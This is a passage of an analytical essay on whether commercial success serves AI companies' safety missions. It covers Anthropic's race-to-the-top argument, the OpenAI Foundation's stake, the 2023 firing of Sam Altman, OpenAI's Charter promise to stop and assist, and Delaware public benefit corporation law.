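Amodei's most detailed example is about hiring. When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of some responsible practice, X, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies so. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail", and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.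 Amodei compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly and in many places at once.

These mechanisms need different amounts of success. Publishing a safety technique requires almost none, since a university can do it, though rivals may pay more attention to a method that already works in a leading product. A company that keeps the technique secret for commercial advantage gets no credit here. Hiring requires more success, because rivals will only worry about losing people to a company those people would consider joining. None of the mechanisms obviously requires being first, since Google would have reason to worry if an able researcher turned it down even for the second-best laboratory in the world.

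The hiring story also comes from the person whose strategy it supports, and being "much more interested in X" is not the same as adopting X. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but thinks other companies may overestimate how much X matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to say they care about it. The overestimate would be harmless if X were a good practice, and he thinks the effects are usually good.

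Independent evidence on whether rivals are improving is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI now leads the industry in risk assessment, thanks to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall. This is roughly what a race to the top should look like, with competitors catching up and sometimes overtaking. However, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all received failing grades. If Anthropic's success is leading rivals to improve, it doesn't seem to affect all of them, and the least safe company could still cause a catastrophe.

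The index also describes a norm that moved in the other direction, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up their earlier bans on military uses of AI between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's objection that the index's method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify. That objection affects the ranking more than the finding about military work. Competitors evidently copy each other when they loosen restrictions as well as when they adopt precautions.

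Even where safety practices have converged upwards, it's hard to know why. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. The blog post *Two Anthropics* points out that large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed similar frameworks anyway, which makes the race to the top harder to disprove than it looks. CA23 gives Anthropic more credit, saying that it has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. That seems about right to me, but Amodei's reliance on the theory requires a stronger claim.

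Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the race to the top. A leading company has more power to raise others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". For example, a rival might copy Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons because customers have come to expect them, but also bring forward its next training run by six months because Claude is winning those customers. Anthropic's success would have caused both changes, and whether the world was safer would depend on which had the larger effect.

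In the worked example, r is therefore the difference between two effects. A company that delays loses some of its power to improve its rivals' practices, which raises the risk, but it also puts them under less pressure to hurry, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger in general. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the added pressure, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to the top, and he considers Anthropic's "top" still badly inadequate. He also notes that a company can run the race to the top from second place, as Amodei's footnote allows. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence over rivals' practices but speeds them up much less, second place might be the better position for a company with this mission.

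### Growth as a source of philanthropy

OpenAI can argue that its commercial success funds philanthropy, however its rivals behave. In October 2025 it finished a reorganisation that left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation and owning part of it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) put the stake at about $130 billion and wrote that it will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company". The Foundation will use the money for philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical defences against the harms of AI. It will also receive extra shares if the company's valuation reaches a certain level.

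This does turn success into something other than more success, but the same argument would work for almost any business. A cancer charity that owned a tobacco company could fund more research the more cigarettes it sold, and few people would accept this as a reason to sell more. Philanthropy can justify a profitable activity only if the grants do more good than the activity does harm.

In the worked example, suppose a foundation owns a quarter of the trillion-dollar company. The delay that costs the company $20 billion costs the foundation $5 billion. Leaving aside any effect on rivals, the delay was worth $70 billion to the public after subtracting the postponed benefits. The foundation should therefore object only if each dollar of its grants does more than $14 of good. Some grants may well do that, particularly those for neglected safety research. But the foundation would need to be confident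 that its extra spending would do that much good, and couldn't just point to the size of its endowment.

Restraint would also reduce charitable giving only if the Foundation would otherwise have spent the money. OpenAI's initial commitment of $25 billion is less than a fifth of the $130 billion stake, so the Foundation could keep every promise it has made so far even if the stake fell by $5 billion. Restraint would reduce what it might give one day, which is a real loss but a more distant one than the appeal to philanthropy suggests.

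In a better version of the argument, someone who wants to fund safety research might sensibly hold shares in an AI company as insurance. The shares are likely to be worth the most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when the world will most need money for safety. But this is only a reason to own the shares, and the owner can still vote to slow the company down. Grants made after a catastrophe would also come too late, as Hart and Zingales's point about separable harms implies.

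The Foundation is supposed to keep the company to its mission, but its wealth now depends on the company's value. Whenever it has to decide about a costly delay, it will be able to cite its philanthropy as a respectable reason to say no.

### What would have happened without the company?

A mission-driven company gets credit only for the difference it makes. If safety research, good laws and better practices would have come about anyway, the company's success did not cause them. The same test applies to harm, which is why people who defend building AI often add that others would build it regardless.

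Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the AI safety community, argues that Anthropic fails this test badly. Several of its founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that showed how much could be gained by scaling up. Ellen thinks no other company was then prepared to train language models on that scale, and that a product like ChatGPT might have taken years longer without the founders' work. They then started Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI. Ellen concludes that both steps brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did afterwards could make up for it, and that Anthropic is still reckless even if it is less reckless than OpenAI.

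An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, and that the two of them disagreed about whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee cited private information without giving details, so outsiders can't easily assess the reply. Other defenders argue more usefully that if everyone who worries about the risks refuses to work at the frontier, the people who remain will on average care less about safety, and the world may gain only a little time. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much time it gains. Three extra years to prepare would be very valuable, but three months might not justify leaving the work to less careful people.

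Probably no one can settle what would have happened in the early years without Anthropic, but a company deciding about its next model doesn't have to. Amodei describes the aim of the strategy as making AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without Anthropic. A hospital that saves thousands of lives a year should still postpone an operation if the anaesthetist is drunk. Likewise, even if Anthropic has achieved its aim, it doesn't follow that it should release a given model in March rather than June. The relevant comparison is between releasing the model and waiting, not between releasing it and closing the company.

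Conversely, someone might agree with Ellen that the company should never have existed and still want it to stay at the frontier now, if its leaving would only make room for xAI.

### At what point would the company stop?

If a company values success as a means, its leaders should be able to say when they would give it up. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account of the company's thinking, described two such circumstances. The author expected Anthropic to remain able to switch to a plan that didn't require keeping up with the "top players" if a better idea appeared, or if its leaders could see that the company was drifting from its mission.

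Amodei still accepts the principle. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a significant commitment for the head of a trillion-dollar company to put in writing, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and the people making that judgement would lose billions of dollars by stopping. The commitment also covers only the case in which safe AI is impossible. A company that believes AI can be built safely might still have good reason to hold back a model that it hasn't yet made safe.

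Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, has pressed Anthropic on this question. In 2023 the company promised to act as if alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary, and to raise the alarm if alignment did prove that hard. Samin asks how the company would recognise that situation, who would have to be convinced, and what it would then do. Samin also advises Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

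Some employees have decided in advance what would make them leave. The employee who answered Ellen had a written list before joining, and added to it as Anthropic created new policies. It included severe or wilful violations of the company's safety policy, misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that helps choose the company's directors. The employee had also resolved not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay. That resolution is an exclusionary reason in Raz's sense, applied to one person's share of the company's success. A company could do the same by stating publicly which findings would make it stop, and by giving the decision to someone who doesn't own its shares. Anthropic's policy used to include similar commitments to pause unilaterally, but the company dropped them in February 2026.

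The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could help by reporting when a condition holds, but only if the company has stated that condition.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a more demanding standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they expect to do it more safely than their competitors, must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. He is confident of this obligation, but not of whether building the technology is right in the first place. On this view, a company can't treat the race as a fixed fact when it decides about restraint and then spend most of its influence on winning. Amodei could reply that his proposals for legislation and for coordination with China are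 an attempt to meet this standard. They would be more convincing if Anthropic had stated how much of its own lead it would give up to get them.

### Can the company judge its own success?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that turned these doubts into a public campaign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Samin, Soares, the economist Oliver Hart, and Geoff Ralston, the investor who believes that profits can drive AI safety.

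The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the coalition as a rare one. Its breadth is striking, but it is also a reason to be careful about what the signatures prove. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably didn't sign because he wants Anthropic to slow down. The signatories share a distrust of one company's claims about itself, which someone can hold without believing that restraint would make the world safer.

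The organiser Dan Hendrycks described the common ground more precisely when he warned about any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). This is an objection to how people inside the company reason. If they believe that they are more careful than their rivals, anything that keeps them ahead looks good for the world, and they can defend each compromise as necessary to stay ahead. The technology analyst Thompson (2026) did not share the signatories' alarm, but he argued similarly in June, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

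The best evidence for this is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left about two years later, partly out of doubt that the company's existence had made the world better off. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that it attracts altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. The company's strategy had also shifted. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

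Another former employee, Jacob Coxon, was harsher. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he was resigning after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic because he believed both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. According to Soares, Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

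Two departures from a company of thousands could be unrepresentative. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, which might mean that most employees are satisfied with how it makes these decisions, or that people with large shareholdings and colleagues they admire find it hard to leave. Still, one would expect the shift Zarkesh describes if success were gradually turning from a means into an end. One would also expect it if the leaders had honestly learned that being at the frontier works better, which is how Amodei explains it. He told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly.

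The two explanations predict different behaviour when safety and success conflict. A company that had come to value success for itself would compromise on safety whenever safety required a large commercial sacrifice. Amodei's reply to his critics therefore rests on a list of choices that, he says, required large sacrifices from Anthropic and made AI safer. He thinks they far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Amodei grants that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each choice.

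## Can a mission require a company to give up its success?

Most calls for restraint would, if followed, reduce a company's revenue or its lead. But in November 2023, a lawyer warned OpenAI's directors that they might be about to destroy the company.

On Friday, November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back. By Monday Sutskever had joined them, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing. Altman returned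 after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### The lawyer's warning and Toner's answer

*One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) summarises the account Toner gave the Wall Street Journal that December. A lawyer for OpenAI told her that firing Altman might cause the company to collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she didn't resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic.

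The lawyer made an extreme version of the argument from success, appealing to the company's survival rather than its growth. Toner answered that even the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission". The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports her reasoning that the for-profit arm was not "by definition" necessary for the nonprofit to achieve its purpose.

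Toner has consistently denied that the dispute was, as people often retell it, between directors who wanted to slow AI down and an executive who wanted to speed it up. After leaving the board she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work", and that the decision was about whether the board could supervise the company. She repeated this in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

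Sutskever testified that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury found against Musk, but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about Altman. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributes the crisis to "interpersonal tensions" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

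Safety did play an indirect part. Toner later alleged in a podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board false information about the company's formal safety processes. A board needs safety information it can trust to decide sensibly whether to hold back a model. So the directors may have been defending their ability to choose restraint in future, although none of them was proposing it then.

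### Was the answer logically sound?

Toner's answer needs only two premises: OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and OpenAI's survival could in some circumstances make that less likely. Both are hard to deny. A charity founded to cure a disease has no reason to continue once the disease is gone, and it should stop sooner if its treatment turns out to spread it.

Toner said only that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission, which is much weaker than saying that the mission required it. That was enough to answer the lawyer, who had treated collapse as a breach of duty whatever the circumstances. But to justify letting the company collapse, the directors also needed to show that this would serve the mission better than their other options, such as a reprimand, closer supervision or Altman's return.

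A critic can also use OpenAI's Charter against her. It says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to be effective. If that's right, a nonprofit that has lost its company has no means of pursuing its mission, and its directors have failed at their one job. But the mission concerns what happens to humanity, and under the Charter it is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else to achieve it, so the mission could still succeed even if OpenAI became ineffective.

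A better objection is that collapse is hard to reverse. A board that keeps a company going can still close it next year, but it can't rebuild a company that has fallen apart. When the evidence is unclear, that is a good reason to wait. However, it assumes that the board will still have the power to act next year, and three of the four directors who fired Altman had lost their seats within a week. If a board that is losing control waits, it may never get another chance to close the company.

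### Would collapse have served the mission?

The practical case against the board is much stronger. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was ready to take in the people who left. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had offered an AI project to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. OpenAI's collapse might therefore have moved its work to an ordinary profit-seeking company with no nonprofit board above it.

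A simple model shows what the directors would have had to believe. Suppose that a fraction m of OpenAI's capability reassembles at Microsoft and the rest disperses harmlessly. Suppose also that the work is k times as risky there, because nobody at Microsoft has a duty to put the mission first. If risk is proportional to capability, collapse lowers the total risk only if

mk < 1.

If k is 1.5, collapse helps only when m, the share of the capability that moves, is less than two-thirds. Nearly all the staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft already supplied the computing power, so m could have been close to 1. In that case, collapse would have made things worse for any k much above 1.

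A defender of the board can reply that k was probably close to 1. The critics assume that the nonprofit's oversight was worth keeping, but the directors fired Altman because they thought it wasn't working. If they were right, the world would have lost little by moving the same people to Microsoft. But if k is 1 and m is close to 1, collapse barely reduces the risk, and it still delays whatever good the work would have done. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, complained that the directors could have "set back the world’s path to the tremendous benefits of artificial intelligence". The model leaves those benefits out, and including them makes collapse look worse.

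The defender has more to say about m, because threatening to quit is easier than quitting. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction, so his signature didn't show that he had come to trust Altman or wanted to work for Microsoft. Toner later said that the staff believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of OpenAI, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Some of them, though nobody knows how many, might have stayed or scattered among other companies if the board had held out for another two weeks.

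It's fair to blame the directors for not preparing better. By Toner's account, they had considered the firing for weeks but told almost nobody because they expected Altman to fight back. When he did, they had no detailed explanation ready for the staff, who had little reason to take their side. Altman ended up in a stronger position than before, though the directors had meant to strengthen OpenAI.

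After the firing, OpenAI's directors discussed an alternative to collapse or surrender, which was a merger with Anthropic. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's testimony, Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about it. The Marketing AI Institute reports that the talks soon failed because of what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", and that Toner disputes his account of her part in them. A merger would have partly answered the objection about Microsoft, since OpenAI's models would have gone to a company that also had a safety mission, but many staff might still have left.

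### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI had already described in its Charter one situation in which it would stop trying to build AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but said a typical trigger might be that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

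This promise follows from OpenAI's mission. Brockman explained why in *Greg Brockman*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, soon after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm. He said OpenAI's real goal wasn't to build AGI itself: "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity." If someone else was further ahead and pursuing the same goal, he said, OpenAI would not try to "leapfrog" them. The promise would be absurd for a company that exists to make a profit. Such a company might sell itself to the leader for a good price, but it would have no reason to help a rival take its customers.

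Brockman reasoned that several teams in a race can see that a slower path is safer, but each expects to lose if it takes that path, so they all take the fast one. By the same reasoning, if the team in second place stops chasing, the leader can be more careful with less risk of losing.

If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can be more careful, but how much more depends on how far behind the third company is. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of the next company. If OpenAI stops, the lead grows from three months to five. OpenAI's researchers and computing power might extend it considerably further, so the promise to assist matters as well as the promise to stop. But if the third company is only a week behind OpenAI, stopping alone adds only a week to the lead. Brockman recognised this problem and said that the commitment "can’t just be unilateral" and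 that other serious developers should make similar ones.

The trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure that chance for a competitor whose best models are secret. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help, and it would have a strong commercial reason to say no. And because the promise applies only when someone else is ahead, if two rivals both made it and each believed it was in the lead, neither would have to stop.

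A company can also easily postpone a promise that depends on AGI if it is unclear when AGI has arrived. The Charter's definition seems to describe a threshold that a project either has or hasn't crossed. But in the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn’t played out like that at all". He now calls AGI an "almost" blurry thing.

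OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, which is the obvious candidate for its help given why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. *The MisAnthropic Statement* would deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious enough to qualify.

### Does the promise still hold?

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission from OpenAI's charter but omits the charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project.

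That conclusion goes a little too far, because OpenAI left the promise out of the newer document without withdrawing it. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But the company seems to work from the newer document. In the public policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. Altman also promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he didn't mention the Charter or explain the omission. OpenAI therefore still publishes the promise but gives no sign of planning around it.

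The closest equivalent in the new principles is a passage on resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the Charter's commitment because Altman only predicts that collaboration will be needed, and he assumes that OpenAI will eventually proceed.

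But Altman's passage could apply whether or not OpenAI is in the lead. The Charter's promise doesn't require OpenAI to slow down while it is ahead, which is when its own models are likely to be the most dangerous. If Altman turned the passage into a commitment and said what would count as a serious unsolved problem, it might be more useful than the promise it replaced.

Altman still says that the mission would come first if it ever conflicted with investors' returns. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), he also said that OpenAI was willing to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and its shares fell, he replied: "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don’t know." He thus accepts what Toner told the lawyer, but only in a mild form, because a company whose shares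 have halved is still in business. Altman felt very differently when OpenAI's existence was at stake in 2023. He told the court that he had watched years of his work "about to be destroyed" and that it "felt like an incredible betrayal".

### When a mission permits anything

Toner appealed to the good of humanity to defend risking the company, and Khosla condemned her for it on the same grounds. If closing a company and doubling its size are both compatible with its mission, that compatibility is not a reason to do either.

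Directors can use a vague mission to excuse a bad closure. The Decoder reports that before the firing Altman had criticised Toner over a paper she co-wrote, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude, and that he had allegedly tried to get her off the board. A sceptic could suspect her of presenting a personal quarrel as a service to humanity. Sutskever's memo and the other directors' votes make that unlikely, but the phrase "consistent with the mission" doesn't rule it out, because a director with worse motives could have said the same thing.

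Companies more often use a mission to justify expansion, since people with shares, salaries and large plans usually prefer it. In his principles, Altman explains OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by its belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the public, and leaves out the alternative of many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore describe its growth as decentralisation while remaining a central supplier.

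Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had changed its corporate structure a great deal around an "invariant" mission. That may be true, but the mission hasn't restricted the structure very much if it has fitted a pure nonprofit, a company with capped profits and, since 2025, a public benefit corporation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman write that their belief in human empowerment and control gives them a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how far superintelligence can outstrip people. These aims are compatible, just as a doctor's concern for a patient is a reason both to prescribe a drug and to limit the dose. But a competent doctor can say which dose would be too high, and will have decided that before the patient asks for more.

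Despite its faults, the promise to stop and assist did something similar for OpenAI's mission. It specified an event that outsiders could at least argue about and an action that OpenAI would then have to take, even though it would lose a great deal by doing so. Altman's principles contain nothing as specific. He writes that he can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but he doesn't say how anyone would know when such a period had begun.

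## How much weight do law and company charters let success have?

Whether the law requires directors to pursue profit depends on what kind of company they direct and what its founding documents say. People often claim that directors always have to, which is a milder version of what a lawyer told Helen Toner when he warned that she would breach her duties if OpenAI collapsed. If directors always had to pursue profit, the argument from success would need no ethical defence, because they would have no choice.

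### The same delay under four rules

The delay in the earlier worked example cost a trillion-dollar company $20 billion. The lower risk of catastrophe was worth $1 billion to its shareholders, so they lost $19 billion overall. The public gained $70 billion, leaving aside any effect on rivals.

The directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to shareholders, who can enforce them by voting and suing. Directors could probably withhold the model even though these duties seem to require its release. American courts apply the business judgment rule, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls a bedrock doctrine, and don't second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board could say that a reputation for caution will earn the company more than $19 billion over the next decade, and a court would probably not check the calculation.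 Directors therefore have more freedom than Friedman thought they should use.

Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. By the same reasoning, the directors of an ordinary AI company might have to sell it to a more reckless rival that offered enough.

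A public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to avoid this. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law defines the form, and section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter). Neither section sets how much weight each interest gets.

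Suppose a director treats the last two as a single public interest, gives it weight w, and gives the shareholders' returns weight 1 − w. The director will vote for the delay if

70w > 19(1 − w),

which means that w must be above about 21%. A director who gives the public a quarter of the weight will hold the model back, and one who gives it a fifth will release it. A court would probably accept either vote, because the business judgment rule covers this balancing too. Section 365 adds that owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. The law is much stricter with a judge who owns shares in one of the parties.

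OpenAI used to have a stronger rule. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) quotes the operating agreement of the company's for-profit arm, which said that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Under that rule, the company had to accept a delay that served the mission, however much it cost shareholders. It could let profit decide only between options that served the mission equally well.

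The rule may have cost OpenAI money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. But Lovely points out that Bloomberg had reported one of those rounds as oversubscribed, so the lawyers, who were arguing for a new structure, may have exaggerated.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to drop the rule. A PBC would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. In May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October the two officials let a revised reorganisation go ahead on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains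 the condition most important to the argument from success. The PBC's directors must decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without considering shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". On all other issues they balance interests as the directors of any other PBC do.

Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can't truthfully claim that the law requires them to maximise profit. Delaware law allows Anthropic's directors to choose the delay but doesn't require it. OpenAI's directors must choose it if they think it serves the mission, and they must not consider their shareholders' $19 billion when deciding.

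### Leaving a reason out

OpenAI's current rule differs from one that gives safety a very large weight, because under a weighting rule a large enough gain to shareholders can still outweigh safety. If directors gave the public interest 99% of the weight and shareholders 1%, they would still choose a release worth $7 trillion to shareholders over a delay worth $70 billion to the public. As an AI company grows, its shareholders have more money at stake, so a fixed weight protects safety less and less.

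The alternative is what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, a father has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the son's interests. The father would like to give up his job and write a book, which he couldn't afford to do if the boy went to an expensive school. Because of the promise, he must leave the book out of a decision in which it would otherwise count, however badly he wants to write it.

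OpenAI's directors have in effect made the same promise about safety. They are not allowed to act on shareholders' losses from a delay, whether $19 billion or $1.9 trillion. They cannot use those losses even to break a tie, which the old operating agreement seems to have allowed.

The rule restricts the directors' reasons but still lets them make a profitable choice. Suppose two directors vote to release a model, one because it will help medical researchers and the other because it will raise the share price. Only the first has followed the rule. Outsiders can't see the difference, and the second director can easily give the first one's explanation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of OpenAI's critics that includes Nathan Calvin, therefore asks the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the reasoning behind each important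 safety decision. These records wouldn't prove what a director was thinking, but they would make a bad explanation easier to spot.

An exclusionary reason also has limited scope. The father's promise about schooling doesn't stop him from considering his book when the family plans a holiday. OpenAI's rule covers safety and security, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying. Spending on computing power is another plausible gap. The directors could consider shareholders' returns when they approve a contract worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A year later, they would have to ignore those returns when deciding whether to delay a model for safety reasons, even if the company by then needed the model's revenue to pay for the contract.

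It is unclear who decides whether something is a safety issue. The condition applies to every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, so the committee can probably make it apply to a question by taking that question up. A September 2024 document sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain called for its release in November 2025.

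### How success can return as a means

Suppose the father could not pay any school fees if he gave up his job. Under the promise, he may consider his salary because his son needs it, but not because he wants it for himself.

Commercial success can still influence OpenAI's safety decisions in the same way. A director may not object to a delay on the grounds that it will cost shareholders $19 billion, but may object that it will leave OpenAI with less money for safety research or less influence over less careful rivals. The attorneys general also made the PBC adopt the Charter's principles for carrying out the mission, which include the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. A director who wanted to put growth first could quote the Charter in support.

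This is a weakness, but the rule still means the director can't just cite the $19 billion. Someone has to explain how the money would reduce the risk, and by how much, and that explanation can be wrong. In the worked example, the delay is a mistake only if it raises the risk from rivals by more than 0.07 percentage points.

One way to test the director's objection is to imagine that the lost revenue would go to an equally careful competitor. That competitor could pay for the same research and have the same influence, so a director who cares only about the mission should hardly mind. One who still objects is probably thinking about OpenAI's shareholders. If the revenue would really go to a reckless company, the objection is legitimate, and the other directors can ask for evidence about that company.

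### Who could stop a release at OpenAI?

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the clearest power to stop a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's, but can attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer. Zico Kolter was chair when the new structure took effect. The committee also oversees safety practices while models are being developed, but the memorandum doesn't expressly mention a power to stop a training run.

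This power depends on the people who hold it, and when the reorganisation took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the PBC. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards have to supervise, for the nonprofit, decisions they helped make at the PBC. They must attend annual training on the difference between the two roles, but Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could consistently keep them apart. The group also thinks it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

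The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can dismiss them, but it is unlikely to do so because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the nonprofit's agreement. The Foundation began with 26% of the shares. With that stake, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about 90% of the other shares (66.7% divided by 74%). That percentage will fall if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks.

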